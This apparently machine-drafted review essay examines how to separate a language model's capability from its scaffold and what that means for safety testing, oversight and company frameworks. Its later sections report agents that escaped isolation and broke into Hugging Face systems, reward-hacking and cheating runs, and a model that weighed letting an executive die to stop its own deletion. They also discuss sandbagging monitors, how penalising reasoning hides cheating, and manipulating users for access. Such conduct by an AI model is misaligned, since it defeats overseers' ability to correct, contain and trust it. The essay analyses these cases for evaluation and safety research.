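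A model is "trying" in this sense if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, whether or not the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by checking that the output changes when a relevant detail of the input changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. In the example of the shop's discount bug, moving the extra discount to another file should change the agent's fix, but rewording the bug report should not. An agent that had memorised a published fix would probably not change it when the discount moved.

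The evaluator then discards outputs that were not attempts. Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 repair tasks and solves 60 of the other 80. Its raw score is 60%, but it succeeds in 75% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs. They also leave open how to test whether a system that contains language models as parts is trying. This matters for agents because a run of several hundred steps can include real attempts, detours and cheating.

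On this account, the model consists only of its weights and architecture, while prompts, sampling methods and scaffolds are background conditions. A fair comparison therefore tests each model under the conditions that suit it best, which is close to comparing best-scaffold scores. The account also requires that the model be trying to do the task, which excludes some scaffolds that would make those scores meaningless, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat.

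But Harding and Sharadin call this boundary "largely conventional" and add two qualifications. Anything that stays fixed across all evaluations can sensibly count as part of the model, so if every evaluation used mini-SWE-agent, its loop would be part of the model. Scaffolding that becomes complex enough can count as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model. If the 85-call scaffold is that complex, as it might be, the original Qwen model never had the ability to solve 43.6% of the problems, whereas it did if the scaffold is only a background condition. Harding and Sharadin give no threshold for complexity, so their account can't settle this case.

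They have a clearer answer for a model that outside software prevents from using a skill. Their example is a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce harmful output but lacks that ability in that deployment, because the filter "masks" it. Missing network access could mask an ability to browse in the same way.

### Capability and affordance

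Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, make this last distinction more precise. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for influencing the world that is available to an AI system, such as internet access. They define three sets of capabilities:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any possible affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
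- Reachable capabilities are what it could do with its present affordances and any others it could obtain from where it is.

Each set contains the next smaller one:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

If a model knows how to browse but has no internet access, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. Browsing is also reachable if the model can get itself connected. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a system such as GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it could find a calculator to add them.

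The two accounts differ over what has the capability. Harding and Sharadin attribute it to the model and treat a prompt as a background condition. Sharkey and colleagues attribute it to the AI system, which includes prompts and retrieval databases as well as weights. Suppose a developer adds the manual for a hacking program to a system prompt, and the model can then use the program. On the first account, the prompt may have let the model show an ability it already had, while on the second, it created a system with different absolute capabilities. The two sides can disagree about this even if they agree on every test result.

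### The case that training restores the distinction

Agentic reinforcement learning may make it possible again to tell a model's own capability apart from its scaffold. A good result from a scripted agent could reflect the script as much as the model, but a trained model with a shell makes most of the choices itself. Sang and colleagues describe the aim as an agentic model that "effectively becomes the system itself". If training achieves this, a test in a simple scaffold measures something close to the model's own skill.

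Some results suggest that a model's own capability can be told apart from its scaffold. Models trained with temporary advice often kept their gains after the advice was removed, and Claude Fable 5.2 lost only 0.4 points when it moved from its native scaffold to a Bash shell.

The main objection is that a thin scaffold is still a particular scaffold. A small gap between two good scaffolds means the model doesn't depend much on the differences between them. It may still depend on what they share, such as a complete history and readable error messages. For example, a missing time limit made Kimi K3 fail the image-editing task in Pi. A defender of restoration can answer that such faults are easier to find and fix in a hundred lines of code than in a long pipeline. That seems right, but the scaffold still contributes to the result, even if its contribution is easier to identify.

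McAteer predicts that engineers will keep deleting the parts of scaffolds that models have absorbed, until what remains mainly serves "human attention rather than … the model". In *Agent harness engineering*, an article from the software company Red Hat, Shaket (2026) separates capabilities that move into the model from permissions, isolation and policy, which the surrounding software must enforce. If what remains in the scaffold is mostly rules about access, it should be easy to tell apart from the model's own capability.

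Memory is the obvious exception, since agents such as Kimi-Researcher still needed a separate program to manage their context on long runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general trend as the reverse, with developers progressively moving work out of the model and into external structures. Memory stores the agent's state, skills store expertise, and protocols organise its interactions. People can inspect and reuse these structures.

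Both descriptions can be accurate, because training has taken over many choices, such as when to search and what to delete, while software holds more of the records, as in Harness-1. This division only partly supports the restoration argument. It makes the model's decisions visible, but the quality of those decisions still depends on the records the model sees.

### The case that training erodes it

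Training in one scaffold can teach a model about that scaffold as well as the task. A model trained with a Python interpreter that kept its variables did far worse when the interpreter reset. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude in Claude Code while also adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. Each would then improve with the other, but the model might become less useful in other companies' scaffolds. Their data can't show whether this has happened.

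They also consider what a thief would gain. If model and scaffold fit each other closely, stealing only one gives much less than full performance. If a scaffold works well with any model, leaking it could improve many models. This suggests that one practical way to measure how separable the two are is to test how much other models gain from a scaffold built for one. Claude Code's scaffold code leaked by accident in March 2026, so this comparison might be possible with a leading commercial product.

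The best reply to the fitting argument is that a poorly fitting scaffold hides a model's skill without removing it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out an ability could indicate how hard it is to elicit. Qwen3.5-4B's results are consistent with this idea. A little training sharply raised its score in Codex, and before that training it could already repair far more bugs running in Pi than in Codex. But Harding and Sharadin also count a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its score is only indirect evidence about the original.

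McAteer argues that "A loop doesn't add capability to a model" but amplifies what the model already has. Under a standard assumption, the theorem on external memory by Gai and colleagues contradicts this for some problems, such as deciding whether a graph contains a path. They conclude that a scaffold can give a model "a profound gain in representational power".

The theorem describes exactly what the model computes and what the scaffold stores, so the two can still be told apart. But it undermines any attempt to divide the credit between them. If the model and the scaffold each solve nothing alone but solve every problem together, the claim that 60% of the success belongs to the model has no clear meaning. A tester can still describe what each part does and measure what happens when one of them changes.

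van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, connect this problem to the extended-mind debate in philosophy. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking if the person reliably consults it, because it then does the job of memory. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such a notebook to the logs and facts that a scaffold stores for a model. An ability that the bare model lacks may therefore exist in the whole system. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, adding explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination between models into reasonable play.

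The extended-mind view counts a notebook as part of a person's thinking only if the person reliably consults it. In experiments by Lin, Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded written skills far more often than Qwen3-32B did. By the notebook standard, the same kind of file could count as part of one agent's thinking and hardly at all as part of the other's. Whether the surrounding software counts as part of the agent therefore depends on how the model uses it.

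Examining and editing a model's internal activity can sometimes locate an ability more directly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board in the network's internal activity. When they edited it, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using the information. If an agent instead kept a map in a file, a similar test would be to edit the file and see whether the agent's moves change. However, van Duijn and colleagues found almost no research of this kind on the internal workings of agents as they interact. For now, most evidence about where an agent's abilities lie comes from changing its surroundings and comparing scores.

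Evaluators also can't hold the scaffold fixed when models write their own tools, because each model finishes the run with software it wrote itself. They can instead fix the starting conditions and treat everything the model builds as part of its performance. On this view, Claude Opus 5's score of 40.0 on ARC-AGI-3 is fair for a model given a nearly empty project, five practice games and two chances to revise.

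This works for one run but becomes harder when tools are kept for later runs. Programs that Voyager had written and saved helped AutoGPT complete Minecraft tasks it had always failed without them, so Voyager's output became part of AutoGPT's scaffold. To compare models fairly, a tester would have to list inherited tools among the starting conditions or delete them. Gundlach and colleagues mention that stronger models might design the tools they need as they go, which would reduce the need for advanced scaffolds, but they think it more likely that scaffolds will stay as important as they are now or become more so.

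### Skill, machinery and permission

We can avoid some of these disputes by sorting the parts of a scaffold into three kinds, according to whether changing the model's weights could make up for their removal. A part supplies skill if new weights could replace it, and permission if no weights could because it gives the agent access to something outside itself. The third kind is machinery, the software that runs commands, stores records, repeats attempts and checks results. Weights can take over some of its work but not all of it.

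| | Skill | Machinery | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the discount example | Knowing to search the whole project | The loop, the shell and the saved history | Which files the agent may change |
| Can training supply it? | Often | Many of the choices, some of the search, none of the execution | No |

There is strong evidence that models acquired skills through training. They learned to reconsider their reasoning, to search again after reading the first results, and to follow procedures that had previously been given as written advice. They improved less consistently on unfamiliar tasks.

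The scaffold machinery that training has moved into the model is mostly control. o1 learned to change its approach without an outside search program, and Kimi K2.5 was trained to divide work among subagents. Some storage can also move inside. Sang and colleagues describe MemoryLLM, which keeps a set of memory vectors within the model and updates them as it runs. But the student model distilled from the 85-call scaffold recovered less than half of the scaffold's benefit, and a program still has to execute every tool call.

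Training can't give a model permissions, but it can affect how the model uses them. For example, a model may learn to ask before it deletes a file. Sharkey and colleagues would call that a propensity, a tendency to do one thing rather than another. The model can still delete the file unless something outside the model prevents it.

The boundaries are unclear in several places. Written instructions are part of the scaffold, but they can supply skill. Sharkey and colleagues say that scaffolding programs influence a system's affordances while scaffolding prompts shape its capabilities, so a scaffold with both falls into both categories. A shell is both machinery that runs commands and permission to run them. Sharkey and colleagues treat access to a code interpreter as an affordance, while *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists executing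 code as a capability and uses "affordances" for a system's components and design. One audit could therefore list a shell as an affordance and another list it as a capability.

Limits on computation are just as hard to assign to either the model or the scaffold. In the interpreter experiment, a cap of 25 tool calls per turn determined whether a model's habit of relying on saved variables caused some waste or near-total failure, even though such a cap looks like a permission. Information is also a mixed case. Weights can replace some kinds of access, since a model that has memorised an encyclopaedia may not need permission to open it, but they cannot contain tomorrow's prices or send an email.

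A system's skill can also help it gain more access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that without access to email infrastructure, a system can't use its ability to communicate by email, however good. It also warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. Sharkey and colleagues make the same point about a system connected to the outside only through a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it could persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities would be far larger than its contextual ones.

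Agents can also get past restrictions without persuading anyone. Shaket describes how, in July 2026, agents under evaluation at a leading AI lab escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They had the skills to get internet access even though they weren't permitted to use it. A list of an agent's permissions therefore describes what it can do only if the agent can't defeat the software that enforces them.

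## Consequences for safety testing and oversight

In 2023, when AutoGPT was new, safety researchers were already arguing about whether an agent is safer when its skill is in its scaffold or in its weights.

### The 2023 dispute

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had supported the evaluation project that later became METR and wanted it to publish more about what agents could do. One reason was that he thought agents built from language models were an unusually safe route to powerful AI. A system like AutoGPT pursued its goal through steps that a person would rate highly, and people could read what passed between the steps. Developers did not have to define a measurable goal that the system could game. Better scaffolds would also let them reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to have learned to deceive their trainers.

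Christiano also worried about an "overhang". If companies spent billions on models and only millions on scaffolds, a later burst of spending on scaffolds could raise performance suddenly. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents in 2023 would slow it by about half a day later, when time to prepare would be more valuable.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments. He thought this was the fastest way to make agents capable, but that the results would be hard to audit or align. He also doubted that splitting a task into subtasks, as AutoGPT did, worked better than good prompting on more than a few tasks, though he accepted Voyager as a good counterexample.

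Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from training on human ratings of replies. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its written reasoning and its use of tools would widen. Habryka predicted that written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to what a model was doing, and that reasoning inside the network would take over.

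The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took a position close to Christiano's in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They described an agent that stores its goals in ordinary sentences and calls a language model to plan. People could predict its behaviour from what it appears to want and believe, much as they predict one another's. They argued that this eases three problems: rewards that a system can earn in unintended ways, goals that carry over badly to new situations, and networks that nobody can interpret. In their view, the rise of such agents should lower estimates of the risk from misaligned general AI about tenfold.

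Yum objected in 2024 that alignment work also makes AI systems more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system.

Others in the debate identified three possible sources of an agent's goals. The agent may imitate a goal-directed person in its training text, training may select it for success at some task, or a programmer may write the goal into the scaffold. A written goal is the easiest to oversee because people can read and edit it. On this view, developers could safely train models to answer small questions truthfully, but should avoid training them to succeed at large tasks in the outside world. They should also be wary of automatically selecting scaffolds by their performance on one fixed set of tasks, which might favour goals that nobody had written down.

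### How the predictions fared

Developers did what Habryka expected, and the gains were often large, as with R1-Zero in mathematics and Xiaomi's model on long software tasks. Habryka's doubts about elaborate decomposition also proved fairly accurate in coding, where a loop and a shell are now often enough, but less so in web research, where subagents and rules for discarding history still raised Kimi K2.5's scores considerably.

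Christiano was closer to right about written reasoning. Trained models write much more of it than earlier models did, and tools doubled one Moonshot model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Later in the same discussion, one participant argued that only the hardest problems need visible steps, since models answer most difficult questions correctly even when they have to start answering immediately. Another replied that models still could not reliably combine two facts without writing, and that larger models were not much better at it. The clock experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues partly support both sides, since small models learned to do without written totals but were then less reliable on unfamiliar numbers.

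Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. That now looks too hopeful, given the agents that looked up published fixes during training. But his reasoning applied to agents whose every step a person would approve, and outcome rewards don't require that approval. He suggested improving performance with written reasoning and decomposition, then training the result back into the model, with rewards for the process. EvoIn and context distillation are closer to this plan than training on test results is.

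Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument now covers only part of a typical agent. The user's goal is still a sentence in the prompt, but the model's habits in pursuing it come from training and can't be edited as text. In the discount example, an auditor can read the scripted agent's code in advance and find the rule to stop after three failures, but can observe the trained model's tendency to restore a file and try another fix only when the model runs.

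Developers also went against both pieces of advice about selection. They train models on whole tasks, and systems such as HarnessX select scaffold edits by their scores on a fixed set of tasks. People can at least inspect those edits, because they are code.

### How far the written reasoning can be relied on

An outcome reward does not favour readable reasoning, since any text that leads to a pass earns the same score. Penalising suspicious reasoning could make cheating harder to detect. Suppose a grader lowers the reward whenever a model writes that it will look up the published fix. Training then makes those words less likely, but the model can avoid the penalty by looking up the fix without mentioning it.

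METR asked OpenAI how it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before relying on the model's reasoning. OpenAI replied that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning. METR then examined 81 runs with visible reasoning, from two versions of the model.

Thirty of these runs came from staged scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let an executive named Kyle die. It never took the harmful action. But in one run it wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", referring to Kyle's plan to delete it, before deciding not to interfere. Someone who saw only the model's actions would not have known it had considered this.

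In the other 51 runs, METR had a monitor based on GPT-5 look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. If a share *p* of runs contains such reasoning and the monitor catches 79% of it, the chance of finding none in 51 independent runs is

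(1 − 0.79*p*)⁵¹

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.07. The result therefore makes frequent sandbagging unlikely, but it could still happen in a few of every hundred runs. Real sandbagging may also be harder to spot than the artificial kind, and a model that sandbags without writing about it leaves little evidence for this monitor to detect.

Cheating was easier to detect than deliberate failure, which can look like an ordinary mistake. A cheating agent usually leaves evidence in its commands as well as its reasoning. A similar monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. It flagged 27 of 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of those.

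METR also found odd wording, such as a worry that some solutions might be invalid because of "code illusions". There was limited evidence that the model used less of this language than GPT-5, so readability did not obviously get worse. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample, and thought the model could easily recognise the tasks as tests.

These measurements date from November 2025, and later models may differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that its assessment may underestimate models' covert capabilities and how often they recognise that they are being evaluated.

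A readable record is already useful for catching ordinary mistakes. Most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated contained evidence of the error before they failed. An overseer reading the record during the run could act on that evidence even if the agent doesn't.

### What a plain test can find

When scaffolds supplied much of an agent's skill, testing a model at release could miss abilities that later scaffolds would add. For example, a tester in March 2023 could not have known how much Voyager's saved programs would later help AutoGPT in Minecraft.

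Training on whole tasks makes some of that improvement happen before release. If a model has learned to search a whole project for a bug, a tester with a loop and a shell can see it do so. This should reduce the overhang Christiano described, but has not eliminated it. Claude Opus 5 still did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with human-guided scaffolds than with its own.

A developer can't withhold a trained skill by keeping its scaffold private. In 2023, a company could have sold access to a model and kept back the program that made it good at breaking into computers. Once training has put that skill in the weights, any customer who can write a short loop may be able to use it. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests or use other software to block them. But if people can download the weights, they can run the model without that software and train it further to stop refusing.

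Search programs, memory systems and checkers can still add abilities that a test without them misses, as the 85-call scaffold did for Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics. A poor fit between model and scaffold can also hide a skill that is already in the weights. Qwen3.5-4B could hardly repair software in Codex but did far better in Pi. A tester who used only Codex would have underestimated the model, and someone with the weights could have closed much of the gap between the two scaffolds with a little training.

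A model's native scaffold can also affect its score. GPT-6.1 Terra did worse with only a Bash shell, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better with METR's own scaffold than with Codex. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should therefore try the native scaffold and several others, and give most weight to the highest score that holds up on new tasks.

### METR's case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on this model shows that a safety judgment requires much more than a test score. METR had to judge whether six more months of development at OpenAI could produce a model that made AI researchers more than ten times faster, or one that could acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help.

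It started from the model's time horizon (the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success), then looked for reasons the estimate might be too low.

| Analysis | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| With cheating counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| With both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

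Some tasks were faulty because they assumed affordances that METR's agent lacked. Failing such a task reveals nothing about the model's skill.

METR then projected how fast the figure might grow, based on the past progress of OpenAI's models. It allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier and took a value near the top of the range of projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit.

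Even at that limit, an agent would fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. METR also argued that people would still have to check the agent's work. If reviewing and correcting code takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand, the work can go at most ten times faster, however quickly the agent writes. METR concluded that the risk was low unless progress broke sharply from its earlier trend.

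The argument also relied on information that only OpenAI had. OpenAI told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities
- it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically (elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance)
- it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight

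METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

An outside tester can find out what a model does with a shell, but not what OpenAI's staff can do with a scaffold the tester has never seen. Training reduces this problem to the extent that it puts the scaffold's skills into the weights. For skills that still depend on the scaffold, the tester has to rely on the developer's word or get access to the developer's tools.

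### What company frameworks count as dangerous

AI companies publish safety frameworks that state which abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are inconsistent about whether their thresholds apply to the model alone or to the model with its scaffold.

| Threshold | Condition, shortened | What has to meet it |
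|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | The model |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Develops exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | "A tool-augmented model" |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Completes the full cycle of making a biological threat without human help | The model, connected to tools and equipment |
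| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon | An AI system |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | An AI system that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access |
| Anthropic, automated research | Could replace all the company's research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | The models, or the pace of progress |

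Each of the two Critical conditions in the table includes an alternative that refers only to the model, such as planning and executing new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". OpenAI thus treats tools and access as conditions under which the model has the ability, much as Harding and Sharadin do. This is the cautious choice, because the designation still applies when a particular customer lacks those tools.

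Whether a model crosses Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on its surroundings. The same weights could fall below the threshold in a chat window and above it in a system that helps train the next model. A tester would have to examine what the system can do, what it can access, and how closely people check its work.

Defining a threshold by its result avoids having to divide the credit between model and scaffold. But it also matters what prompts a new assessment. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Because both triggers refer to models, the policy doesn't clearly require a new analysis before the next regular report if someone builds a much better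 scaffold for a model Anthropic has already assessed.

Companies broadly agree that testers should try hard to bring out a model's abilities, so that they don't underestimate it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this practice, called full elicitation, among the elements that the policies share. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. That fits the evidence on scaffolds, since a later scaffold may always do better.

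Anthropic's elicitation requirements have become less specific. Its first policy included a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. The current version sets no elicitation standard, though Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous. Matching an adversary is a more useful standard than a fixed share of compute, because testers can use it to decide which scaffolds to try. For a model with open weights, it would also mean testing which capabilities further training can bring out.

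These documents matter beyond the companies that write them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). That framework was still based on the Preparedness Framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to revise the Preparedness Framework.

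### Stolen weights and leaked scaffolds

Anthropic's policy repeatedly discusses the theft of weights but never mentions the theft of scaffolds. For its more serious thresholds, it recommends that the industry protect weights at roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Focusing on weights makes sense if they hold most of an agent's skill.

The leak of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 exposed a scaffold but not the Claude models. Someone with the code could study its prompts and tools or connect it to another model. To run Claude in it, they still needed a service that held Claude's weights, where the provider could monitor requests and close accounts. Someone who stole the weights would need expensive hardware but no account, and could train the model further.

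The two losses also differ in how much ability they transfer. When Li and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 in its worst scaffold scored about three times as high as the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in its best. A thief with strong weights and a mediocre public scaffold would therefore probably have a better agent than someone with a good scaffold and weak weights. The comparison doesn't include DeepSeek's model in Claude Code, so it can't show how much the leaked code would help.

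A leaked scaffold can still do damage because it may reveal how the software checks permissions, which helps an attacker look for gaps. The developer can rewrite those checks and release a new version, but it can't change or recall a stolen copy of the weights. The weights also don't include the permission checks, so a thief can run the model and give it whatever access they choose.

The developer's own agents need outside limits too, because only the surrounding software can enforce permissions and isolation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them.

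OpenAI and Anthropic both combine training with controls outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside work on the model's behaviour. Anthropic groups the security of model weights with isolated environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. Constantin estimates the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.
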